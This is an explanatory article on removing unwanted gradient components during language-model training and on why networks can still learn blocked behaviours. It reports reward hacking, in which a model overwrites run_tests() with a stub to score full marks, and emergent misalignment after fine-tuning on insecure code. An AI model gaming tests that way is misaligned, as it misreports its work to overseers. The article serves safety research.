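# Removing unwanted gradient components during training, and how networks learn the behaviour anyway

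## Background: how training puts a behaviour into a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training measures the network's errors on examples and adjusts every parameter to reduce them, repeating this thousands of times. The same adjustments can teach both what the developer wants and whatever else the examples contain. A language model trained on flawed computer code can pick up hostile opinions along with the coding habits, and a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to tamper with the tests. Some researchers have therefore tried to find the part of each adjustment that teaches the unwanted behaviour and subtract it before the parameters change. This works in some experiments, but in others the network still learns the behaviour in a way the subtraction did not block.

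### Loss, gradient and one training step

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and zero if it was 1.

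The gradient is the list of small parameter changes that would most quickly raise the loss, with one entry per parameter. Training changes the parameters in the opposite direction. For example, suppose a network has two layers with one parameter each, a and b. The first layer multiplies the input x by a to give h, and the second multiplies h by b to give the output. Let x = 1, a = 1 and b = 2, with a correct answer of 3 and squared error as the loss. The output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 3)² = 1.

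Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the gradient one layer at a time, working backward from the loss to the input. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (2 − 3) = −2 per unit of output. The output is b times h, and h is 1, so the gradient's entry for b is −2. One layer further back, the rate for h is −2 × b = −4, and since x is 1, the entry for a is also −4. The gradient for (a, b) is therefore (−4, −2). The update subtracts the gradient times a step size of 0.05, which moves a from 1 to 1.2 and b from 2 to 2.1. The output becomes 2.52 and the loss drops to 0.23.

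The gradient's entry for a depended on the value of b. In the same way, what an early layer learns depends on how later layers use its output. The example also has many solutions, because any a and b whose product is 3 bring the loss to zero, such as 1.5 and 2 or 1 and 3.

In a real network, each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix, h = Wx. The gradient for W on one token is the gradient with respect to h, written as a column, times the input x, written as a row. In effect, each token contributes a change to W that shifts the output in a particular direction for similar inputs, and the update averages these changes over a batch of text.

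### Layers and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that update one vector per token, called the residual stream. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers, which is typical of a small model. Each layer has two parts that read from the stream and add their results to it. Attention reads the vectors of the current and earlier tokens, so it carries information between places in the text. The feed-forward part, or MLP, uses only the current token's vector. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that all the components share. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

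Because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, what layer 5 writes is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between subtracts it. Suppose layer 5 adds 3v, where v is a vector of length 1. A neuron in layer 20 multiplies each entry of the stream by a weight and sums the results. It receives the full 3 from layer 5 if its weights point along v, and nothing if they are perpendicular to v. Training builds both what layer 5 writes along v and the later weights that read it, since backpropagation strengthens the writing only to the extent that some later layer uses v to lower the loss.

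### Directions that stand for behaviours

The numbers a network computes while it processes text are its activations, and the residual stream is the most studied set of them. A direction is a unit vector in activation space or weight space that researchers take to represent a concept or a behaviour. To find one, researchers usually average the activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not. If a two-number activation averages (3, 1) when the model flatters the user and (1, 1) when it does not, the difference is (2, 0), which scales to a unit vector of (1, 0), the direction for flattery. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as topic or grammar.

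Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy, using a method adapted from Chen and colleagues. For each trait, they prompted a model to show it and, separately, to show its opposite. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only answers that passed on both. They averaged the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of each answer, then subtracted the mean for the opposite answers from the mean for the trait answers. To test the vector, they added a scaled copy of it to the residual stream while the model wrote and measured how much more of the trait appeared. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, usable vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and these early vectors could still steer the finished model.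 The direction for a trait like evil is therefore present long before any fine-tuning on harmful data.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) builds directions in two other ways. It uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and it also takes directions straight from the final matrix, where each token's row is the direction that raises that token's score.

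All of these are estimates. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tests one such direction by activation ablation, subtracting it from the activations while the network computes. Removing the direction from every layer reduced the number of responses that showed the behaviour under study from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50. Removing a second direction, fitted on the other half of the data, reduced it from 23 in 50 to 5 in 50. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, an angle of about 35 degrees, so the two halves of the data gave similar but not identical estimates. Some of the behaviour remained after either direction was removed.

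### Fine-tuning, LoRA and GRPO

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it on narrower data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are prompts paired with example answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it leaves out the prompt tokens (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The model therefore learns to produce answers given the prompts, but not the prompts themselves.

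Much fine-tuning research uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 32 (the number of columns in B), training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Everything the model learns in fine-tuning is in the product BA, separate from what it already knew, which makes it convenient to study.

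In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it writes itself. A program or another model gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the model write a group of answers to the same question. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two, rewards of 3 and 1 give advantages of +1 and −1. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so if an answer contains one line that cheats and ten honest lines, the update encourages or discourages all eleven equally.

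Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO update a network in similar ways. *DeepSeekMath* describes both with one formula, in which the update that makes each token more likely is multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 for supervised fine-tuning, while for GRPO it comes mainly from the advantage, and a negative coefficient makes the token less likely. An intervention that edits gradients can in principle be used in either.

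### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with a reply that contained a security vulnerability (dataset as described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The users had not asked for insecure code, and the replies did not warn them about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment.

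The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it too. They also got it from bad advice on health, law and car maintenance, and from reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

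Betley and colleagues trained two controls. One used secure code in reply to the same requests and produced no broad misalignment, which rules out training on code in itself as the cause. The second, more informative control kept the insecure replies but changed the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. It produced no broad misalignment either. Since the loss excludes the prompt tokens, both insecure datasets trained the model to produce the same text and differed only in context. Betley and colleagues suggested that a helpful assistant would write vulnerable code for a teacher, but that giving it to an unsuspecting user takes something like malice, which the model then generalizes.

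The educational framing worked even though the models still learned to write insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational version write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original. A model can therefore learn the coding habit without the malice. The timing also supports this, because in the Schreiber and Goldstein runs that ended in misalignment, the models had on average acquired 93% of the coding skill by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared.

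Some of the misalignment that the educational control seemed to prevent was later found in GPT-4.1, tied to a cue. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with that model and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when the same questions came with a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. With the same note, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o models trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%.

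Emergent misalignment also corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" direction that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts its persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, and argues from this that they help cause the misalignment rather than just describe it afterwards. This fits with such directions forming early in pretraining. Fine-tuning on insecure code probably only has to strengthen a malicious persona that the model already has.

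### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Steering RL Training*, which later serves as a benchmark for countermeasures, gives a clear example. A small model, Qwen3-4B, writes solutions to programming problems, and the environment scores each one by calling run_tests(). The model's code can define a function with the same name, which overwrites the real one, so a solution that defines a run_tests() containing only "pass" gets full marks whatever else it does. Nobody told the model about the flaw. It hacked, or tried to, 0.09% of the time before training, and hacked about 79% of the time after training with GRPO.

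GRPO's arithmetic shows how such growth can happen. The model wrote sixteen answers to each problem. On a hard problem, fifteen honest attempts might fail and earn 0, while one answer happens to use the overwrite and earns 1. The average reward would then be 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.24, giving the hack an advantage of roughly +3.9 and each honest failure about −0.26. The push toward the hack would be fifteen times as strong as the push away from any single honest failure, making the hack slightly more likely on the next hard problem.

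Here the reward itself reinforces the bad behaviour. In the insecure-code experiment, nothing in the loss required hostile answers about history or medicine, but the model learned to give them from the data anyway. In both cases, the behaviour enters the network through the gradient, mixed in with everything else the gradient teaches. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats the gradient from each insecure-code example as a sum of two parts, one that pushes the model toward the malicious persona and one that contains the rest, including the coding task. Ordinary training applies the sum. The paper acknowledges that this neat split is an assumption, but the educational control gives it some support, since it kept the coding task and removed most of the malice. If the gradient does split this way,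 a developer who knows which part teaches the behaviour could try deleting that part.

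## What removing a gradient component does

### The projection formula

Gradient projection deletes part of a gradient with one subtraction. Let g be the gradient and u a direction in the same space, scaled to length 1. The dot product g·u multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the amount of g that points along u. The projected gradient is

g′ = g − (g·u)u

For g = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the dot product is 3, so g′ = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). Training takes its step with g′ instead of g. Because u points along a single parameter, removing the gradient's component along u freezes that parameter. The masking methods covered later do this to whole blocks of parameters. Useful directions usually mix many parameters. With u = (0.6, 0.8), which mixes both parameters, the dot product is 5 and g′ is (0, 0), because g points entirely along u.

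To remove several directions at once, put them in the columns of a matrix U. The formula becomes

g′ = (I − UUᵀ)g

Here Uᵀg computes all the dot products, U turns them back into a vector, and the identity matrix I leaves g unchanged. The directions must be perpendicular, or the subtraction removes their overlap twice. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) together span the whole plane, so removing both from (3, 4) should leave (0, 0), but subtracting the two components separately leaves (−3, 0). Researchers therefore convert their directions into a perpendicular set first, usually by subtracting from each new direction its components along the earlier ones.

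Projection slows learning of the task whenever the task's gradient overlaps with the behaviour's. Suppose the task's gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the developer removes the component along (1, 0). That leaves (0, 0.8), whose squared length is 0.64 instead of 1. A small step lowers the task loss by about the step size times the squared length, so the network at first learns the task 36% more slowly.

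*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for small steps, training can still make progress on the task after projection as long as some of the task's gradient remains. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no other step of the same length that avoids the forbidden direction lowers the loss faster than the projected one. But if the task's gradient lies almost entirely along the forbidden direction, even the projected step makes much less progress than a step along the full gradient would.

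Removing d fixed directions from a random gradient with n entries takes away, on average, d/n of its squared length. For a LoRA matrix with 262,000 trainable numbers, removing ten directions would take away about 0.004%. Real gradients are concentrated in far fewer directions than random ones. Chen and colleagues computed the gradients of 200 examples in which Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses a harmful request, and ten directions contained 78% of their total squared length. For harmless requests with helpful answers, the ten strongest directions contained 29%. How much of the gradient a projection removes therefore depends on the task, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to it.

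### What stays fixed

Let θ be the list of parameters. Each step of plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of g′, and g′ has no component along u, so θ·u never changes. This holds exactly for steps of any size, provided u stays fixed.

Developers care about the behaviour, though, and θ·u is only a stand-in for it. Let B(θ) be the network's loss on examples of the unwanted behaviour, so that a falling B means the network is learning it. For a small change δ in the parameters,

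B(θ + δ) ≈ B(θ) + ∇B·δ

where ∇B is the gradient of B. The approximation is "first-order" because it leaves out terms that depend on the square of δ and higher powers. If ∇B lies entirely within the removed directions, the projected step is perpendicular to it, and B stays fixed to first order. If part of ∇B lies outside them, the step can still change B through that part.

Removing a direction close to ∇B can give less protection than the cosine similarity between them suggests. Suppose ∇B is (0.8, 0.6) and the developer removes u = (1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0.8. With a gradient g = (3, 4) and a step size of 0.1, an ordinary step lowers B by 0.48. The projected step still lowers it by 0.24, so the network learns the behaviour at half the speed.

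Sun and colleagues saw something similar when they used projection to protect a model's general abilities during safety training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. Without projection, its accuracy on SimpleQA, a hard test of factual recall, fell from 3.33% to 1.57%. Accuracy was 1.94% when they removed the gradient of a helpfulness dataset, and 3.17% when they removed the gradient of a truthfulness dataset instead. But removing the truthfulness gradient did not improve instruction-following, which scored 61.74, compared with 63.22 without projection. Removing both gradients gave 3.35% on SimpleQA and 63.40 on instruction-following. The differences are small, but they fit the condition on ∇B that each ability needs its own gradient among the removed directions.

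The guarantee also weakens as training moves away from the point where the developer computed u. Take a network with two parameters x and y, both starting at 0, and let B = x − y²/2. The gradient of B at the start is (1, 0), so removing the (1, 0) component from each update keeps x fixed and prevents any first-order change in B at that point. A first step that raises y by 0.1 lowers B by only 0.005. After ten such steps, y is 1 and B has fallen by 0.5. The gradient of B is then (1, −1), and the removed direction accounts for only half of its squared length.

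Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, prove that projection prevents forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealization of very wide networks in which the gradients of the outputs barely change during training. They also find that these gradients change in real networks, which limits how far the proof applies. Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the projected directions are not updated as the gradients change. Recomputing their two directions every five steps gave 3.35% accuracy on SimpleQA, and every ten steps gave 2.91%. Directions computed once and then frozen gave 1.50%, no better than no projection, though they gave the best score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

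Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as maths problems, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In their theoretical model, safety depends on a small number of sensitive directions, and the fine-tuning gradient starts out nearly perpendicular to them. The curvature of the loss can still push the parameters into those directions, by an amount that grows at least with the square of training time. The damage then grows with the fourth power, so doubling the training time would multiply it by sixteen. They conclude that projecting the gradient away from the sensitive directions gives only temporary protection unless developers keep updating the projection.

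That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which describes ordinary training that begins perpendicular to the sensitive directions. A projection applied at every step would keep the drift along the original directions at zero, but the sensitive direction could still turn, as it did with x and y. Springer and colleagues' experiments measure how much different datasets push on the sensitive directions, and do not test a projection method.

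### Four ways to choose the direction

The formula is the same in every method, but the choice of direction determines what the network can still learn. One option is a fixed direction in activation space, such as the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. For example, take one layer, h = Wx, with input x = (1, 2). If the gradient with respect to h is (3, 4), the gradient for W has the rows (3, 6) and (4, 8). Removing the output direction (1, 0) sets the first row to zero. Training then cannot change the layer's output along that direction for any given input. Removing the input direction (1, 0) sets the first column to zero, so the layer's response to that feature of the input stays the same. Both restrictions apply only to this layer, so the developer has to repeat the removal at every layer that could write or read the direction.

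Unlike activation ablation, removing a gradient component leaves the activations unchanged. A model that already writes something along the removed direction keeps writing it, and only new learning along that direction stops.

Removing a fixed direction in weight space can restrict updates much less. The usual form pairs an output direction u with an input direction v, and removes only the part of the gradient that strengthens the link between them. With both set to (1, 0), the gradient above loses only its top-left entry and becomes (0, 6) and (4, 8). The layer can still learn to write along u in response to something other than v. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, removing an output direction blocks 4,096 of the 16.8 million dimensions of change, while removing one such pair blocks only one.

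To find their pairs, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues first fine-tune the model without protection, so that it learns the unwanted behaviour, and take the strongest pair from the change in each weight matrix. They then discard that model and restart training with those pairs blocked. Blocking a pair keeps the strength of its link, uᵀWv, near its pretrained value, so the model retains any use it already made of the link.

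Chen and colleagues also use fixed weight directions, but remove them only from the gradients of some examples. They want to reduce over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a character in a video game. They take the ten main directions of the gradients that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and remove them from the gradients of the harmless examples that sound dangerous. They leave the gradients of harmful requests unchanged, so the model still learns to refuse those.

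One experiment compared training with and without the projection on the same data. It measured the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer, averaged over harmless requests the model had not seen. In Gemma-7B, ordinary training lowered this difference from 0.187 to −0.086, and training with projection lowered it to −0.141. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training examples. Across three models, the improvement was 8% to 20% larger with projection than without it.

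A third approach recomputes the direction at every step. The developer keeps a set of examples of the behaviour, or of the good conduct it would damage, and computes their gradient at the current parameters before each update, so the direction changes along with ∇B. This takes at least one extra gradient computation per step, and the direction's accuracy depends on the small batch used to compute it. Recomputing also lets the developer check the sign first and remove nothing if the step would already weaken the behaviour.

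The opposite approach keeps a few approved directions and discards everything else. With the approved directions in the columns of V, the update uses g′ = VVᵀg. Suppose g is (3, 4, 5). Removing the direction (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 4, 5), while keeping only (0, 1, 0) leaves (0, 4, 0). This approach blocks unwanted behaviours that nobody listed, unless they lie along an approved direction. It also discards every useful part of the update outside the approved directions, so it needs a good sample of what the training should teach. A later section covers a method that builds its trusted direction in this way.

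### Leaks between the gradient and the update

So far each step has been a multiple of the projected gradient. Most language-model training instead uses the optimizer Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and bases the step on the first divided by the square root of the second. This makes steps larger, relative to the gradient, for parameters with small gradients.

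Adam's rescaling can bring a removed direction back. If the removed direction u is (0.6, 0.8), the projected gradient could be (4, −3), which is perpendicular to u. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, which gives (1, −1). The dot product with u is now −0.2, so the update's component along u is about 14% of its length. A removed direction that points along a single parameter does not return this way, because Adam rescales each parameter separately and a zero entry remains zero.

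The running averages are a second source of leakage. If the developer turns the projection on partway through training, the averages still contain unprojected gradients from earlier steps. If the developer recomputes the direction, the averages contain gradients that were perpendicular to the old directions but may not be perpendicular to the new one. AdamW's weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which moves θ·u toward zero whatever the gradient is. Chen and colleagues turned weight decay off.

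The measured leakage from Adam's rescaling was small. At the end of training, between 3.6% and 4.7% of the length of the rescaled update lay in the removed directions, depending on the model. That was 84% to 89% less than without projection. To prevent leakage entirely, a developer can apply the projection to Adam's finished update instead of to the gradient, which keeps θ·u exactly fixed as long as u doesn't change.

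Taking steps of finite size introduces error with any optimizer. Chen and colleagues checked this by taking one plain gradient step on 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. They used a first-order approximation to predict how much the step would raise the preference for refusal on each harmless request, then measured the actual change. The predictions were not very reliable for individual examples, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual changes of only 0.24 to 0.37 across three models. Curvature may not be the only cause, since a plain step is typically much shorter than an Adam step at the same learning rate. Rounding error could explain some of the mismatch.

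With LoRA, training adjusts the factors B and A, but the model uses their product. *LoRA-Pro* (2024) shows that a small step on the factors has the same effect as a step on the full matrix using a gradient reshaped by the current values of B and A. Removing a component from the full gradient therefore does not remove it from the change in the product.

In the earlier example, the projection set the top-left entry of the gradient to zero, leaving the rows (0, 6) and (4, 8). Let A be the row (1, 1) and let B start as a column of zeros, as in LoRA. The gradient for B is the projected gradient times A written as a column, which is (6, 12). A step of size 0.1 moves B to (−0.6, −1.2), so the product BA has the rows (−0.6, −0.6) and (−1.2, −1.2). The top-left weight has moved by −0.6 even though its gradient was zero. Without projection it would have moved by −0.9, so the projection prevented only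 a third of the change.

If we remove an output direction u from every column of B's gradient, starting with the first step, B never acquires a component along u under plain gradient descent, because it starts at zero. BA therefore has no component along u either, whatever the values of A. An input direction is harder to block because A starts with random values. Even if the projection keeps A's response to that direction fixed, B can still change how that response affects the layer's output.

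For a pair of directions, the developer has to work out how uᵀBAv depends on both factors together and remove that combined direction. This holds only to first order, because the calculation leaves out a cross term in the exact update, the change in B multiplied by the change in A (*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, 2024). These leaks can be small in practice. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured how much of the removed component was present in the finished product BA, where leakage from both Adam and LoRA would appear, and found very little.

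### Origins in continual learning and multi-task training

Researchers first developed these projections to stop networks from forgetting. A network that learns task A and then task B often loses much of its skill at A, because B's loss doesn't measure performance on A. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) stores the gradients of the network's outputs on examples from task A, since that data may no longer be available when task B begins, and keeps every later update perpendicular to them. Each stored gradient has one number per parameter, so a thousand gradients for a model with 7 billion parameters would take 7 trillion numbers.

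The method in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) stores only the main input directions of task A for each layer. This is enough because each batch changes a layer's weights only within the span of the layer's inputs. If later updates avoid the stored directions, the layer gives the same outputs as before for inputs in those directions. The method needs far less storage because each direction is a vector of perhaps 4,096 numbers, while a gradient of the whole matrix has 16.8 million.

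PCGrad, from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), is a method for training a network on several tasks at once. It compares the tasks' gradients in pairs and changes them only if their dot product is negative, which means that a small step to lower one task's loss would raise the other's. It then removes from each gradient the component that lies along the other, and adds up the results. Suppose the gradients are (3, 4) and (−1, 0). Their sum is (2, 4), and a small step based on it would raise the second task's loss. PCGrad changes the gradients to (0, 4) and (−0.64, 0.48), which sum to (−0.64, 4.48), and a small step based on that sum lowers both losses.

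*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad's proof of convergence covers only two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses. With more tasks, the order of the projections matters, and PCGrad works well only if it picks the order at random. According to the paper, this suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

### Projecting against a recomputed safety gradient

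*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies PCGrad's test when companies fine-tune models on customers' data, where a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Its method, SafeGrad, computes two gradients at every step, one from the customer's data and one from a small set of trusted safety examples. If the two conflict, SafeGrad removes the component of the customer's gradient that lies along the safety gradient. It then adds the safety gradient to the update.

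In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The customer's data had 1,000 examples, of which between 5% and 25% were harmful requests with harmful answers. SafeGrad also used 100 safety examples. Training used rank-8 LoRA and AdamW for about 1,000 steps. They then gave the fine-tuned model 1,000 harmful requests and used another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to count the unsafe answers.

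| Harmful share of the training data | Unsafe answers, no defence | Unsafe answers, safety examples mixed in | Unsafe answers, SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| 15% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 32.7% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

On average, SafeGrad reduced unsafe answers from 49.4% to 4.0%, while accuracy on the reviews fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Mixing the safety examples into the customer's data worked about as well when 5% of the data was harmful, but much worse when the harmful share was higher.

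The projection's contribution to this success is harder to judge. SafeGrad also trains on a full batch of safety examples at every step, whereas only one in eleven examples in the mixed data is a safety example. The main results include no run that adds the safety gradient without projecting. The choice of safety loss also made a large difference. Yi and colleagues use the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities on the safety prompts have moved from those of the original model. With 20% harmful data, this gave 4.4% unsafe answers, compared with 11.7% for an ordinary loss on refusals.

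The measured conflict between the two gradients was also slight. Their cosine similarity was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. If the two gradients were equally long, a cosine of −0.05 would mean that the customer's data undid only 5% of the safety gradient's progress at each step. The projection would recover that 5%, but nearly all the benefit would come from adding the safety gradient. If the customer's gradient were twenty times longer, however, it would cancel the safety progress completely and the projection would be essential. A short safety gradient is plausible because the KL loss and its gradient are both zero until the model starts to drift.

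Sun and colleagues offer a cleaner test, because their method only projects. The roles are reversed, since the developer wants the safety training and uses the projection to protect general abilities from it. The method protects two directions, the gradients of a helpfulness dataset and a truthfulness dataset, with up to 200 examples each. In supervised safety training, they recomputed these gradients every 30 steps. Unlike PCGrad, the method removes the components along both directions whatever their sign, so to first order a step can neither harm nor improve the protected abilities.

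On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary safety training raised the score on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, from 44.8 to 90.5, but lowered instruction-following from 64.3 to 57.3 and SimpleQA accuracy from 3.33% to 0.79%. With projection, instruction-following was 63.0 and SimpleQA accuracy was 3.61%, but the StrongReject score was slightly lower, at 87.4. The gap was larger on WildChat, another safety test, where the score was 57.6 with projection and 64.2 with ordinary training. Gradient projection memory, run on the same task for comparison, kept instruction-following at 61.9, but SimpleQA accuracy fell to 1.06%.

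Both methods need more compute. Sun and colleagues' method increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, less than the 4 hours 5 minutes needed to train with 10,000 general examples mixed in. SafeGrad used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning, or about twice as much when it used the ordinary refusal loss.

SafeGrad's test conditions also suited a recomputed gradient. The harmful training examples, trusted safety examples and test requests all came from versions of one dataset, BeaverTails, so the safety gradient represented what the test measured well. A developer trying to prevent emergent misalignment would have less information to work with, because the model gives hostile answers on subjects that the training data never mentions.

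## Why a blocked behaviour can be learned another way

### McGrath's claim

In a footnote to Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, considers training data that implies the model needs to learn some concept. He argues that projecting a predetermined direction for that concept out of the gradient "will eventually fail" because the model will find a new way to express it.

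In the essay's example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate speech improves at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire broke down the gradient with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many directions, each of which tends to match a recognisable concept. It took each direction's dot product with the gradient in the residual stream, weighted it by how active the direction was, and averaged the result over the text. Some of the directions that training would strengthen related to pirates, and others to encouraging language or phrases beginning with "So". A developer could try to delete the pirate directions and keep the rest, but McGrath writes that the model "routes around the projection".

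McGrath explained this more fully in a March 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Components that support talking like a pirate exist all over the model, so if a developer removes the gradient halfway through the network, training will use a later component instead. McGrath said this is why projection "works very poorly".

Neither the essay nor the interview describes an experiment with gradient projection. Goodfire has an interest in projection failing, because it sells interpretability work (the study of what happens inside neural networks) in contracts that start in the seven figures and is developing competing training methods. McGrath said in the interview that the company holds back some results, partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety, so outsiders can check the argument but not any internal evidence Goodfire has.

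### The argument in five premises

McGrath's conclusion follows if five things are true:

1. The loss still rewards the behaviour after the projection.
2. Parameters or directions outside the block can also produce the behaviour.
3. The gradient reaches them.
4. Training lasts long enough for them to learn it.
5. Nothing cheaper satisfies the loss first.

The footnote's wording already includes some of these conditions. "Eventually" allows as much training time as necessary. If a model really needs a concept, the loss must reward it and no harmless substitute can do the same job. On this strict reading, the claim is hard to dispute but may apply to few real training runs. A developer needs to know whether a particular run meets the conditions, and how much the projection achieves if it doesn't.

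### A toy model of rerouting

Three adjustable weights are enough to show a network learning a blocked behaviour through parameters that the block does not cover, which is called rerouting. Let s measure how strongly the network shows the behaviour:

s = ac + kb

An early layer writes the behaviour's direction with strength a, and a later layer reads it with strength c. A separate circuit with weight b also contributes to the behaviour, scaled by a fixed factor k. The behaviour's total strength is s = ac + kb. At the start, a = 0.1, c = 1, b = 0 and k = 0.2, so s = 0.1. The loss is ½(1 − s)², which falls as s rises to 1.

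Let e be the remaining error, 1 − s. Gradient descent changes each weight at a rate equal to e times that weight's effect on s. The effect of a is c, the effect of c is a, and the effect of b is k. To find how fast s grows, multiply each weight's rate of change by its effect on s and add the results:

growth rate of s = (c² + a² + k²)e = (1 + 0.01 + 0.04)e = 1.05e

Almost all of the growth comes from a. Suppose the developer freezes a by projecting the direction (1, 0, 0) out of the gradient for (a, c, b). The initial growth rate falls by 95%, to 0.05e, so the projection appears to work in the first few steps.

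But the error remains, so c and b keep growing until it is gone. Training ends with c = 2.8 and b = 3.6, which gives s = 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 1. The network shows the behaviour as strongly as it would have without the block. Four-fifths of the increase in s came through the separate circuit. The rest came from the later layer, which learned to respond more strongly to the early layer's small existing output.

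The block slows learning. With a step size of 0.1, the unblocked network halves its initial error in 6 steps, while the network in which *a* is frozen takes 139.

The removed direction, (1, 0, 0), was also close to the full gradient of s at the start, (1, 0.1, 0.2). Their cosine similarity, the usual measure, is 0.976. The model still learned the whole behaviour from the small part that the projection missed, because doing so continued to reduce the loss.

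### Whether the loss needs the behaviour

Much of what a network learns in training does not help lower the loss. One example is the hostile remarks that come with fine-tuning on insecure code. They appear because some change to the weights that helps with the code also happens to produce them. If a projection removes that change and the network can learn the code in another way, the loss does not push the network to relearn the hostile remarks.

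A gradient can have a component that points toward a behaviour even when learning that behaviour isn't necessary to reduce the loss. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* measures how the first training step changes a model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers, on questions unrelated to the training data. The cosine similarity between that step and the gradient of the preference was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for ordinary, harmless chat, and 0.000003 for a random direction. In that model, the first step on harmless chat pushed toward misaligned answers about as directly as the first step on insecure code did.

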